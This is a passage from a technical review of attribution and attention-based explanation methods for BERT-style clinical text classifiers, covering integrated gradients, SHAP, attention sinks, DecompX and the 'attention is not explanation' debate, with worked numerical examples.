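
### Completeness and sign

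The scores from integrated gradients add up to the difference between the output for the note and the output for the baseline, a property known as completeness:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i=f(x)-f(x')$$

Suppose a mortality model gives the baseline a logit of −2.0 (a probability of 0.12) and the note a logit of 1.5 (0.82). The scores must then sum to the difference, 3.5. They might be +2.1 for "metastatic", +1.6 for "lymphoma", −0.5 for "ambulating" and +0.3 for everything else. Words with positive scores raised the logit relative to the baseline, and words with negative scores lowered it. When the model chooses between two diagnoses, a word that counts against one counts for the other. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification* (2026) similarly applies a relative of Input×Gradient to large generative models, scoring tokens by their contribution to the log-odds of "high" against "low" risk.

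Any smooth path from the baseline to the note satisfies completeness, so the scores always have the same sum, but different paths divide that sum differently among the words. Sundararajan and colleagues choose the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values.

They also require that two networks with identical outputs get identical scores, and that a feature gets a non-zero score if changing it alone changes the output. *Integrating Confidence, Difficulty, and Language Model Calibration for Better Explainability*, which uses the method for coding clinical documents, states that these two axioms ensure faithful attributions. That is too strong, because neither axiom guarantees that the word with the highest score is the one the model relied on most.

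### The choice of baseline

The baseline should represent an absence of information. A black picture is an obvious choice for images, but text has no clear equivalent. The usual candidates are a vector of zeros, the vector of the padding token (which fills up short inputs) and the vector of the mask token from pre-training.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero vector as the baseline for text, arguing that training tends to leave unimportant words with small vectors. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) found no clear pattern in the scores this produced and suggests that zeros may not suit word vectors. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues against using the padding token because its vector is untrained and could happen to lie close to that of a meaningful word, whereas the mask token has stood in for all kinds of words during training.

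Some measurements support this preference. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with an output near zero, and *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) compared mask and padding tokens on that criterion. At a length of 50 tokens, the output was 0.08 for masks and 0.69 for padding. For a single token both were about 1.4, so the advantage depends on length. The criterion also depends on whether the output is a logit or a probability, since a logit of zero is a probability of 0.5.

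The mask token is a natural baseline for BERT-style models because it appears throughout their pre-training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that models that generate text one token at a time usually have no such trained baseline. With any baseline, [CLS] and [SEP] can keep their own vectors, as in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025), so that their scores are exactly zero. This avoids the high separator scores seen in attention displays.

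The baseline can change which word ranks first. Suppose the gradients are constant along the path, so that a token's score is $g_i\cdot x_i-g_i\cdot x'_i$. If the first term is 1.0 for "sepsis" and 0.6 for "intubated", "sepsis" ranks first with a baseline of zeros. If the second term, with a mask baseline, is 0.8 for "sepsis" and −0.3 for "intubated", the scores become 0.2 and 0.9, and "intubated" ranks first. Both rankings are valid, because each compares the note with a different baseline. A masked note isn't the note of an average patient, so even good scores don't explain why this patient's risk is above average.

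### Steps, outputs and dimensions

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. If the scores don't add up to the difference in outputs, as completeness requires, one needs more steps. *Mitigating Text Dominance in Medical Vision–Language Learning* tried 20, 50 and 100 steps on PubMedBERT and chose between them by convergence and stability, whereas many clinical papers state only the number they used.

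One can explain either the logit or the probability $p$. By the chain rule, the two gradients differ by a single factor:

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i}=p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

At a probability of 0.99, the factor is about 0.01, which makes all the scores tiny. The factor is the same for every token with plain gradients and Input×Gradient, so it doesn't change the ranking. With integrated gradients, it varies along the path and can reorder the words.

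Finally, each token's 768 products must be combined into one number. Summing them preserves the sign and completeness. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) takes a norm instead, which loses both. Similarly, if "clonidine" is split into three word pieces, adding their scores preserves the total, but averaging them doesn't.

### Occlusion, LIME and SHAP

Other methods change the input and measure how the output changes. Occlusion replaces one token at a time with the mask token and records how far the logit falls. LIME runs the model on many copies of the text with random words removed, then fits a linear model to the results and uses its coefficients as the scores. SHAP estimates Shapley values, a concept from game theory. A word's Shapley value is its average effect on the output across every possible order of adding the words. All three methods need many runs of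 the model, about 500 for occlusion on a full BERT input. They can also miss repeated evidence. If a note mentions sepsis twice, masking only one mention may not change the output.

SHAP and integrated gradients can disagree even on the direction of a word's effect. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, applied both methods to a BERT model that detects dementia from descriptions of a picture. Of the 20 words with the strongest average scores under integrated gradients, whether positive or negative, 11 had the same sign under SHAP, one more than the 10 expected by chance. They ran SHAP on only one of five trained models, so differences between training runs may explain part of the disagreement.

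### A test with planted words

To test which methods find the right words, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted artificial tokens that determined the label in film reviews and Wikipedia comments. In the simplest version, one token always meant a positive label and another a negative one. In two harder versions, the label depended on whether two tokens appeared together or on their order. BERT learned the rules almost perfectly, with at least 99.7% accuracy on texts where only the planted tokens determined the label. Models without this training scored 50%.

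The researchers then calculated what share of the planted tokens each method ranked at the top. The table summarizes nine tests on BERT (three datasets with three rules each). The averages were calculated from the published figures.

| Method | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies, "unknown" token for missing words | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
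| Integrated gradients, mask baseline, logit | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline, probability, 1,000 steps | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline, logit | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Gradient, mean of entries, logit | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline, logit | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.36 |

The plain gradient, the simplest method, easily scored best. Saturation can make it fail, but evidently seldom did here. Averaging the gradient's entries instead of taking their norm cut the score by more than half. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference, except in some tests where the probability was being explained.

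These results may not hold for clinical notes. A planted token determines the label alone or with one other token, while the evidence about whether a patient will die may be spread over dozens of words, some of which favor survival. Each result also came from a single trained model. On a recurrent network, an older architecture, plain gradients did much worse on most of the tests and Input×Gradient did better, so the ranking of methods depends on the architecture.

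### What clinical studies have found

*Improved hierarchical patient classification with language model pretraining over clinical notes* (Kemp, Rajkomar and Dai, 2019) gives one of the more informative clinical examples, though it uses a recurrent network rather than a BERT. The network predicted the main discharge diagnosis of patients in MIMIC-III, and Kemp and colleagues computed integrated gradients over single discharge summaries, with a zero baseline and 20 steps. In the published examples, the model responded to the diagnosis only where it followed the words "discharge diagnoses". Other mentions of the same disease had little effect, for instance in a statement that the patient had no family history of diabetes. A comparison model that ignored word order responded to key words throughout the text.

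Kemp and colleagues rightly present this as sensitivity to context, but it also suggests that the model was largely copying a diagnosis a doctor had already written down. That is useful for billing, but we learn little from it about whether the model could recognize an undiagnosed disease. The evidence is a handful of excerpts, so we can't tell how general the behaviour was.

Lyu, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *A Multimodal Transformer*, used a ClinicalBERT to predict death in hospital from notes written in the first 48 hours of intensive care. They computed integrated gradients for every token in their test set of 3,107 stays, removed numbers, separators and tokens of one or two characters, and had a clinician sort the highest-scoring tokens into three groups:

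| Group | Highest-ranked tokens |
|---|---|
| Clinically meaningful indicators | pain, pulmonary, respiratory, vent, cough |
| Unclear tokens | `##tub`, `ate`, `##ated`, `con`, `##hea` |
| Headers and common words | with, year, condition, diagnosis, old |

The first group looks sensible for patients in intensive care. But the published table ranks tokens only within each group and gives no scores, so readers can't see whether "pain" scored higher than "with". Several of the unclear tokens are fragments that would have made sense if rejoined, such as `##tub` and `##ated` from "extubated" (taken off a breathing tube). A word list across patients also mixes different uses of the same word. Lyu and colleagues note that "care" can come from "withdrawal of care", from "response to care" or from a section header.

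The same problem arises in *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* (Kotula, Martin and colleagues, 2025). Its models predict whether a ward patient will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. They receive vital signs, laboratory results and medical concepts that software has extracted from the notes, rather than raw text. For 5,000 patients, the study summed each concept's integrated gradients over all dimensions, time points and hospital stays, then multiplied the sum by $\log(N/n)$, where $N$ is the number of stays and $n$ the number in which the concept appears. The factor is 4.6 for a concept that appears in 50 of 5,000 stays and 0.7 for one that appears in half of them.

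Among the top concepts were "nothing by mouth", "chemotherapy", "transplanted tissue" and "dialysis procedure". These are plausible markers of serious illness, though an order for nothing by mouth may also reflect a planned procedure. Summing signed scores can hide a concept that raises the predicted risk for some patients and lowers it for others, because its scores cancel out. A bigger problem is that the list comes from a model that a hospital would have little reason to use. Kotula and colleagues explained only the simplest of their models that use concepts, and it had the lowest area under the precision-recall curve (a measure of accuracy for rare outcomes) of all six models, at 0.158. The model without concepts reached 0.199, and the best model with them reached 0.208.

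Small technical choices can change what a list of high-scoring words means. In *Multimodal Prediction of Renal Tumor Malignancy*, Fan, Liang and colleagues (2026) explained the predictions of a BERT model that reads radiology reports, and found that "greater", "irregularly" and "huge" scored highest. They read these scores as contributions towards malignancy. But they had summed absolute values, which removes the sign, so a word that strongly suggested a benign tumour would have ranked just as high. The words they highlight in a benign case include "simple", as in "simple cysts".

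In *Building a trustworthy AI differential diagnosis application*, Lu, Tong and colleagues (2023) used the scores to find faults in a model meant to distinguish Crohn's disease from intestinal tuberculosis in the endoscopy reports of 1,271 patients. They trained a Chinese BERT-style model, transferred what it had learned to a small convolutional network, and computed integrated gradients for that network with a padding baseline. The highest-scoring phrases included "Crohn's disease" itself and routine wording about inserting the colonoscope. Doctors put such phrases on a blacklist, and the researchers retrained the network with a penalty on those phrases' scores.

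After retraining, accuracy on ordinary reports barely changed, from 0.84 to 0.83, but accuracy on a noisy version of the data rose from 0.50 to 0.70. "Cobblestone-like", a characteristic sign of Crohn's disease, now appeared among the top features, though some routine phrases about the colonoscope remained. The gain on noisy data matters more than the improved list, because training can also change attributions without changing what a model relies on.

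### Limits of gradient scores

A plain gradient describes only tiny changes to a word's vector, and no real word lies a tiny step away from "sepsis". Integrated gradients covers a longer distance, but the points along its path aren't words either, so the model processes inputs unlike those it was trained on. Discretized versions use points close to real words, but finding those points requires a search. The result still depends on the baseline chosen as the start of the path.

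None of these scores shows how words combine to affect the prediction. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the output is the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, and the baseline for both is 0. Integrated gradients gives the first input a score of 1 and the second a score of 0, even though setting either input to 0 would reduce the output to 0. Shapley values give each input a score of one half. If the inputs stood for "withdrawal" and "care", integrated gradients would highlight only "withdrawal" and Shapley values would highlight both words equally, but neither method would show that the model needed the two words together.

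## Why attention and gradients pick different words

Attention weights and gradients often rank the words of a text differently, even for the same model and prediction, as in Abnar and Zuidema's test on film reviews. Some causes appear within a single attention layer, where a few lines of arithmetic can show them, while others arise only when a model stacks twelve layers.

### A worked example with four tokens

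Take an invented model with one attention head that estimates whether a patient currently has sepsis. The note is "the sepsis resolved", followed by [SEP]. To keep the arithmetic short, [CLS] gives itself no weight, and nothing reaches the classifier except through attention. Each token $i$ has an attention weight $a_i$ from [CLS] and a value score $v_i$, which is the single number left after the classifier multiplies the token's value vector by its learned weights. The logit is the weighted sum:

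$$L=\sum_i a_i v_i$$

| Token | Attention weight | Value score | Contribution to the logit | Gradient with respect to the pre-softmax score | Logit after deleting the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [SEP] | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | −0.213 | 0.888 |
| sepsis | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.411 | −0.193 |
| resolved | 0.10 | −1.5 | −0.15 | −0.186 | 0.561 |
| the | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 | −0.013 | 0.368 |

The contributions add up to a logit of 0.355, or a probability of 0.59.

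The gradient column shows what happens if we slightly raise a token's score $s_i$ before the softmax (the scaled dot product of query and key). The token then takes weight from all the others, so the effect depends on how its value score compares with the current logit:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i}=a_i\,(v_i-L)$$

For "sepsis" this is 0.25 × (2.0 − 0.355) = 0.411, and for [SEP] it is 0.60 × (0 − 0.355) = −0.213.

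To compute the last column, we delete one token and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. Without "sepsis", the other contributions add up to −0.145, and dividing by the remaining weight of 0.75 gives a logit of −0.193. Without [SEP], the logit is 0.355 divided by 0.40, or 0.888, and the probability rises to 0.71.

Four correct measurements of the same tiny model rank [SEP] differently. Attention ranks it first by a wide margin, gradient and deletion both rank it second, behind "sepsis", and size of contribution ranks it last.

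### What an attention weight leaves out

An attention weight does not measure the size or direction of the value vector it multiplies, so [SEP] can have 60% of the attention and contribute nothing. Even a long value vector has no effect on the logit if it points in a direction that the classifier does not use.

Attention weights also have no sign, so they don't show whether a word raises or lowers the logit. "Resolved" correctly lowers it, but an attention display would show the word in a paler shade of the same colour as "sepsis", as if it were weaker evidence for the same conclusion.

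Finally, attention weights add up to a fixed total, so a token that adds nothing to the sum can still change the logit by taking weight from other tokens. [SEP] lowers the logit from 0.888 to 0.355 in this way. Neither its attention weight nor its contribution of zero shows this effect.

Gradient attributions use the gradient of the token's input vector $x_i$, which affects the logit by two routes:

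$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}=a_i\,\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial x_i}+a_i\,(v_i-L)\,\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial x_i}$$

The first term covers changes in what the token passes on, and the second, changes in how much attention weight it receives. The attention weight multiplies both terms, so the two methods are related, but an attention display leaves out everything else in the formula.

### The weight on [SEP]

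The 60% in the example is realistic. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through BERT-base without fine-tuning it. The passages had up to 128 tokens, two of which were [SEP], so an even spread would give [SEP] about 1/64 of the attention, but in layers 6 to 10 [SEP] received more than half. Heads in the earliest layers attended more to [CLS], and those in the last layers to full stops and commas.

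[SEP] probably doesn't gather a summary of the passage for other tokens to draw on, since more than 90% of its own attention went to the two [SEP] tokens. If it were gathering a summary, its attention should be spread over the whole passage. Clark and colleagues suggest that weight on [SEP] works as a "no-op", an instruction to do nothing, when a head's function doesn't apply. For example, one head in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs with 87% accuracy, but for words that are not nouns, it puts most of its weight on [SEP].

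"What Does BERT Look At?" computed the gradient of BERT's pre-training loss with respect to each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, where the weight on [SEP] becomes high, the gradients for that weight become very small, so increasing or decreasing attention to [SEP] hardly changes the output.

This is good evidence that [SEP] passes on little information, but it doesn't rule out dilution, because a gradient with respect to one attention weight holds the other weights fixed. In the four-token example, that gradient is the value score, which is 0 for [SEP]. Even the gradient with respect to the pre-softmax score can mislead. Suppose [SEP] had a weight of 0.97 and the other three tokens shared the rest in the same proportions as before. The logit would be 0.027 and the gradient for [SEP] only −0.026, yet deleting [SEP] would raise the logit to 0.888. The gradient reflects only the effect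 of a small change in the score, and with so little weight on the other tokens, a small change barely moves the logit.

Clinical displays usually come from fine-tuned models, which Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) studied in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*. They fine-tuned BERT-base on seven general language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a film review or deciding whether one sentence implies another. They examined the last-layer attention vector of [CLS], which many clinical papers display. [SEP] received the most weight on four tasks, and manual inspection showed that punctuation did on the other three. Some heads gave nouns or negations more weight after fine-tuning, but the amounts were negligible compared with those for [CLS] and [SEP].

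The same study also gives a reason to distrust heads that look meaningful. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled heads by making them give every token the same weight. Two of the 144 heads in the pre-trained model linked words with a recognizable semantic relation, such as "he" and "agitated" in "He was becoming agitated", but disabling either of them didn't lower accuracy on any task. On every task, disabling certain single heads improved performance, by up to 1.2 percentage points, and disabling the whole first layer improved one task by 3.2 points.

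Neither study used clinical text. The closest clinical evidence comes from Putelli and colleagues, who found that most heads in the last layers put much of their weight on [SEP] in Italian CT reports. Punctuation also makes up a large share of some attention explanations in medical coding.

*A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), a survey of over 150 studies of BERT, warns against leaving special tokens out of the analysis if attention to them affects the prediction. The example supports this warning, since the rescaled attention weights of the three words would produce a logit of 0.888 instead of the model's 0.355.

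### Measuring the length of what a token passes on

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, put the missing value vector back into the score. They write the output of a head for token $i$ as

$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j), \qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)\,W^O$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $f(x_j)$ is the value vector of token $j$ after the head's output matrix $W^O$ has transformed it. Norm-based analysis scores each token by the length of its whole term, $\|\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)\|$, in place of the weight alone.

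They applied this to pre-trained BERT-base on 992 of the Wikipedia passages from Clark and colleagues' study, and the high scores for special tokens and punctuation largely disappeared. For [SEP], the rank correlation between the attention weight and the length of $f(x)$ was −0.69, so large weights tended to multiply short vectors and the two cancelled out. The correlation was −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens.

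Common words also had shorter vectors. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and the length of its vector was 0.75, compared with 0.06 between its rarity and its attention weight. BERT therefore reduces the influence of common words through vector length, which a display of attention weights can't show.

The method addresses only part of the problem. A vector's length has no sign, so in the four-token example "resolved" would score 0.15 and appear to support sepsis. The score also doesn't depend on the classifier, so a vector that changes the prediction gets the same score as an equally long one that has no effect on it.

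### Why models put weight on empty tokens

*Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) examines the few extreme internal values that make it hard to store BERT's calculations in 8-bit numbers. In a BERT-base model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another, more than 97% of these outliers occurred at [SEP], full stops and commas. The attention head associated with them often put almost all its weight on these tokens, whose value vectors were close to zero. The head's output was therefore close to zero, so each token's existing vector passed through nearly unchanged.

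A softmax can't give any token a weight of exactly zero. To get close, training has to push the scores further and further apart, and this produces the outliers. Bondarenko and colleagues therefore gave the heads an easier way to do nothing, a clipped softmax that stretches the weights a little and then cuts them off at 0 and 1:

$$\text{clip}\big((\zeta-\gamma)\cdot\text{softmax}(x)+\gamma,\;0,\;1\big)$$

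With $\gamma=-0.03$ and $\zeta=1$, every weight below about 0.03 becomes zero, and the weights no longer have to sum to 1. Pre-training BERT this way reduced the largest internal value from 735 to 20 and slightly improved perplexity (a measure of prediction error), from 4.49 to 4.41. This supports the no-op account more strongly than any inspection of attention maps, because the experiment changed the supposed cause and the outliers nearly vanished.

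Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that a one-layer softmax model has to attend to an empty token to do one simple task. When a trigger token appears, the model must output the average of the tokens up to that point, excluding the empty first token. At every other position it must output zero. The model can do this almost without error only if it puts nearly all its attention weight on the empty token wherever there is no trigger.

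The head puts weight on the empty token because its weights must sum to 1. If that weight went to ordinary tokens instead, the value matrix would have to shrink them to almost nothing, leaving the head nothing to average when the trigger came. In a model with several layers, at least one layer must put weight on the empty token in this way at some position. Ran-Milo also constructs a model that solves the task without putting weight on the empty token, by replacing the softmax with a function whose outputs need not sum to 1.

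Large generative models show the same pattern, usually with the first token of the text, which is called an attention sink. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the first token in a typical prompt. They argue that the sink is useful because it slows down the mixing of information between tokens. To test this on another model, Gemma 7B, they changed a single word, for instance "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread to the vectors of other tokens. It spread much further when they removed the first token. This is an example of dilution in a real model, because removing the sink changes how all the other tokens mix even though the sink itself has little to pass on.

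The no-op account may not cover every case. *Attention Sinks* (2025) proposes a "Catch, Tag, Release" mechanism and constructs a two-layer model in which [SEP] marks the tokens after it and the second layer uses the mark to compute an average. In such a model, the sink passes on information that later layers need.

Attention sinks don't have a single cause across architectures. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in that model to three interacting components, but other models have sinks without one or another of them. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) gave each head a learnable sink, a dedicated place for unused attention weight, yet the first token still received substantial attention in several heads. All this work makes the [SEP] pattern in BERT less mysterious, but it concerns generative models or artificial tasks, so it doesn't establish how the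 pattern arises in a clinical encoder.

### Different weights, same output

Suppose the attention weights in the four-token example were 0.05 for [SEP], 0.28 for "sepsis", 0.17 for "resolved" and 0.50 for "the". The logit would still be exactly 0.355, but the display would highlight "the".

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) shows that different attention weights can give the same output in BERT too. Each head averages value vectors of 64 numbers each. If the text has more than 64 tokens, some value vectors must be combinations of others, so weight can shift among them without changing the average. Requiring the weights to stay positive and sum to 1 removes only a little of this freedom. For a 512-token input, the weights can change in at least 447 independent directions while the head's output stays the same. In the paper's terms, the weights are not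 identifiable from the output.

Brunner and colleagues then split the attention matrix into a part that has no effect on the output and a remainder, which they call effective attention. In pre-trained BERT, effective attention lacked the peaks that raw attention showed on [SEP] in the middle layers and on punctuation in layers 10 to 12. The two are normally identical for texts of up to 64 tokens and diverge as the text gets longer. But effective attention can be negative, so its weights can't be read as shares of a total. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers a variant whose weights remain a probability distribution.

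In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) point out a gap in the proof. It assumes the weights can take any values, but a head computes them from queries and keys, which also have only 64 numbers each. This limits the attention matrices a head can produce, so it may be unable to produce some of the alternatives. They conclude that attention is more identifiable than the original result suggested, though still not unique for long inputs. They propose changing the sizes of the key or value vectors to reduce the problem.

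Even without the gap, the result would show only that part of the attention pattern in a display may have made no difference to the output. This concern applies to most clinical models, which process well over 64 tokens at a time. The result wouldn't show that attention has no influence, because a trained model computes only one set of weights for a given note, and those weights help to produce the output.

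### Mixing across layers, and the route around attention

Brunner and colleagues also measured how strongly the layers mix information from different words. They passed 408 sentence pairs through pre-trained BERT and computed the gradient of each internal vector with respect to every input token. A token's share of a vector is the size of its gradient divided by the sum of all tokens' gradient sizes.

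After the first layer, a token contributed a median of 30.6% of the vector at its own position. This fell to 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after the last layer. In the last two layers, another token contributed the most at 30% of positions. An attention weight in layer 12 therefore applies to a mixture of words, whereas gradient attributions are calculated for the input words themselves.

A simple linear transformation could still recover the original token from 93% of the last-layer vectors. So there is some basis for labeling a position in layer 12 with its input word, but the label leaves out most of what the vector contains.

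Information can also bypass attention through the residual connection, which adds a token's old vector to the output of the attention heads in each layer. If [CLS] picks up information about "sepsis" in layer 5, this connection can carry it to the classifier even if [CLS] gives "sepsis" no weight in any later layer.

*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) measured how large this route is by calculating what share of a token's new vector comes from other tokens in each attention block, adding the parts of the block to the calculation one by one. The averages below are for BERT-base on Wikipedia.

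| What the calculation includes | Share from other tokens |
|---|---|
| Attention weights alone | 97.1% |
| Attention weights and value vectors | 85.2% |
| Attention weights, with a fixed half for the residual connection | 48.6% |
| Attention weights, value vectors and the actual residual connection | 22.3% |
| The same with layer normalization, which rescales the result | 18.8% |

About four fifths of a token's new vector comes from the token itself, but judging by attention weights alone, almost all of it would seem to come from other tokens. Attention rollout assumes that attention contributes a fixed half of the vector (third row), which is more than twice its measured share.

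Small changes accumulate across layers, which partly explains why Brunner and colleagues found heavier mixing than these figures suggest. If each of 12 layers kept 81% of the old vector and the shares multiplied, only about 8% of the original would remain. The two studies also measure mixing differently. Brunner and colleagues add up the sizes of the other tokens' separate gradients, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues take the length of the other tokens' combined vector, in which opposing contributions cancel out.

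### Tracking contributions through the whole model

Several methods try to correct for all of this at once. Two of them, GlobEnc and ALTI, multiply scores across layers as attention rollout does, but base those scores on the vectors that tokens pass on instead of the raw attention weights. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023) object in *DecompX* that both methods still reduce each vector to a single number at every layer and omit the feed-forward networks and the classifier.

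DecompX keeps the vectors. It writes the vector of token $i$ in layer $\ell$ as a sum with one part for each input token $k$, and sends each part through the next layer separately:

$$x_i^{\ell}=\sum_k x_{i\leftarrow k}^{\ell}$$

With the attention weights held fixed, the attention heads and residual connections split into such parts exactly. The feed-forward network doesn't, because its activation function is not linear. DecompX replaces this function with a straight line through the origin that gives the same output for the actual input, and multiplies every part by the slope of that line. It also divides the constant terms of the network among the tokens. At the classifier, the parts become one signed score per token for each label $c$, and the scores add up to the logit:

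$$y_c=\sum_k y_{c\leftarrow k}$$

This resembles the completeness of integrated gradients, but without a baseline.

To test the scores, Modarressi and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked tokens with the mask token and measured how far the probability of the predicted label fell. The table gives the average fall for a fine-tuned BERT-base over different shares of masked tokens, and a larger fall is better.

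| Method | Film reviews | Sentence implication | Questions and answers | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.310 | 0.544 | 0.366 | 0.433 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

DecompX clearly did best on all four. When the researchers removed its components one at a time, leaving out the classifier hurt its results the most. This makes sense because without the classifier, a method can't show which label a word supports. In one example, GlobEnc and ALTI gave high scores to words that mattered only for a label the model didn't predict.

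The comparison is somewhat unfair to gradients. The study ran integrated gradients with a step size of 0.1, or about ten steps, which is fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. It also ranked tokens by the L2 norm, which ignores sign, so masking the top-ranked words can remove words that count against the prediction along with those that support it, and the probability then falls less. The four datasets consist of short general texts, and a discharge summary would be a much harder test. Modarressi and colleagues advise further evaluation before anyone uses the method in other settings.

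DecompX also has blind spots of its own. Suppose "sepsis" adds 3 to the input of an activation function that outputs zero for anything negative, and "resolved" subtracts 4. The input is −1, the output is 0, and the line through the origin is flat, so both words score zero at that point. Yet deleting "resolved" would let the full 3 through. (BERT's activation function is smoother, but it also shrinks negative inputs to nearly nothing.)

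The method also treats the attention weights as fixed and gives tokens credit only for what passes through them. In the four-token example, it would reproduce the contribution column and give [SEP] a score of zero, although deleting [SEP] more than doubles the logit. The masking test can't detect this error because it leaves the special tokens in place.

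## What the dispute over attention as explanation has established

Many papers had presented attention weights as reasons for a prediction, but Jain and Wallace (2019) knew of no formal test of that assumption, so they proposed two in *Attention is not Explanation*. If attention explains a prediction, the words with high weights should also score highly on other measures of importance, such as gradients, and moving the attention to different words should change the prediction. They ran both tests on ten datasets, including two from MIMIC-III, and attention mostly failed.

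Their main model is a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a classifier turns the average into a prediction. Each text has only one attention vector, so nobody has to choose a layer or a head. For comparison, they used a convolutional encoder and a projection encoder, which transforms each word's vector without using the neighbouring words.

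### Kendall's tau

To compare two rankings of the same words, Jain and Wallace used Kendall's tau. It goes through every pair of words and checks whether both rankings put the pair in the same order:

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

$C$ is the number of pairs in the same order, $D$ the number in opposite order, and $n$ the number of words. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. Here is an invented example for the text "patient has worsening renal failure":

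| Word | Rank by attention | Rank by gradient |
|---|---|---|
| failure | 1 | 2 |
| renal | 2 | 3 |
| worsening | 3 | 1 |
| patient | 4 | 5 |
| has | 5 | 4 |

Five words make ten pairs. The rankings put three pairs in opposite order ("worsening" and "failure", "worsening" and "renal", and "patient" and "has") and the other seven in the same order, so tau is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$, here 70%.

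Kendall's tau weights every pair of words equally, which can make it misleading for long notes. Suppose two methods pick the same top five words out of 100, in the same order, but order the other 95 at random. About 90% of all pairs then consist of two unimportant words, and tau is only about 0.10, although a display of the top five words would look identical. Tau can also stay high when the most important word changes. If one method ranks the other's top word sixth and otherwise keeps the same order, tau is still 0.998.

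### Agreement with gradients

In the diabetes task, the model uses a discharge summary of about 1,900 words to predict whether the patient has the ICD-9 code for diabetes. In the anemia task, it predicts whether an anemic patient has the acute or the chronic form. The table gives the average tau between attention and two other measures. One of these, leave-one-out, deletes one word at a time and records how much the prediction changes.

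| Predicted class | Gradient, recurrent encoder | Leave-one-out, recurrent encoder | Gradient, projection encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| No diabetes | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Diabetes | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Acute anemia | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Chronic anemia | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.81 |

With the recurrent encoder, attention and gradients put about 70% of word pairs in the same order, which is a Kendall's tau of about 0.4. That is at the upper end for this study. The lowest tau was 0.08, for classifying posts as being about hockey or baseball. The correlation was statistically significant for every clinical note, but this means little because even a tau of 0.03 is significant in a text of 1,900 words.

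The projection encoder does better for a reason that a line of algebra makes clear. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients. With $a_i$ for the attention weight at position $i$ and $v_i$ for the value score there, the gradient for word $t$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t}=\sum_i a_i\,\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial x_t}$$

In a projection encoder, the vector $v_i$ depends only on the word at position $i$. The sum therefore has only one term, which includes the word's own attention weight as a factor, so high agreement is almost guaranteed. In a recurrent encoder, each word affects the vectors at many positions, and its gradient depends on the attention weights at all of them. Jain and Wallace also suspect that this is why the correlations are low. If so, the low correlations largely reflect the encoder's mixing of the words before the attention layer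 receives them.

*Attention is not Explanation* (2019) acknowledges that unimportant words add noise to tau. But noise should lower the correlation in every comparison, and gradients correlated with leave-one-out much better than attention did with either, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average. To limit the noise, *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) uses Pearson correlation, which gives less influence to the order of words with tiny scores. When a recurrent network was trained to keep its word vectors different from one another, the Pearson correlation between attention and gradients was 65% higher on average than in the ordinary network. This too suggests that the mixing of information between word vectors is a real cause of the disagreement.

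### Different attention, same prediction

For their other test, Jain and Wallace left the word vectors alone and shuffled the attention weights among them 100 times, recording the median change in the output. They also searched for an adversarial attention vector $\tilde\alpha$, as different as possible from the original $\alpha$ but with almost the same prediction:

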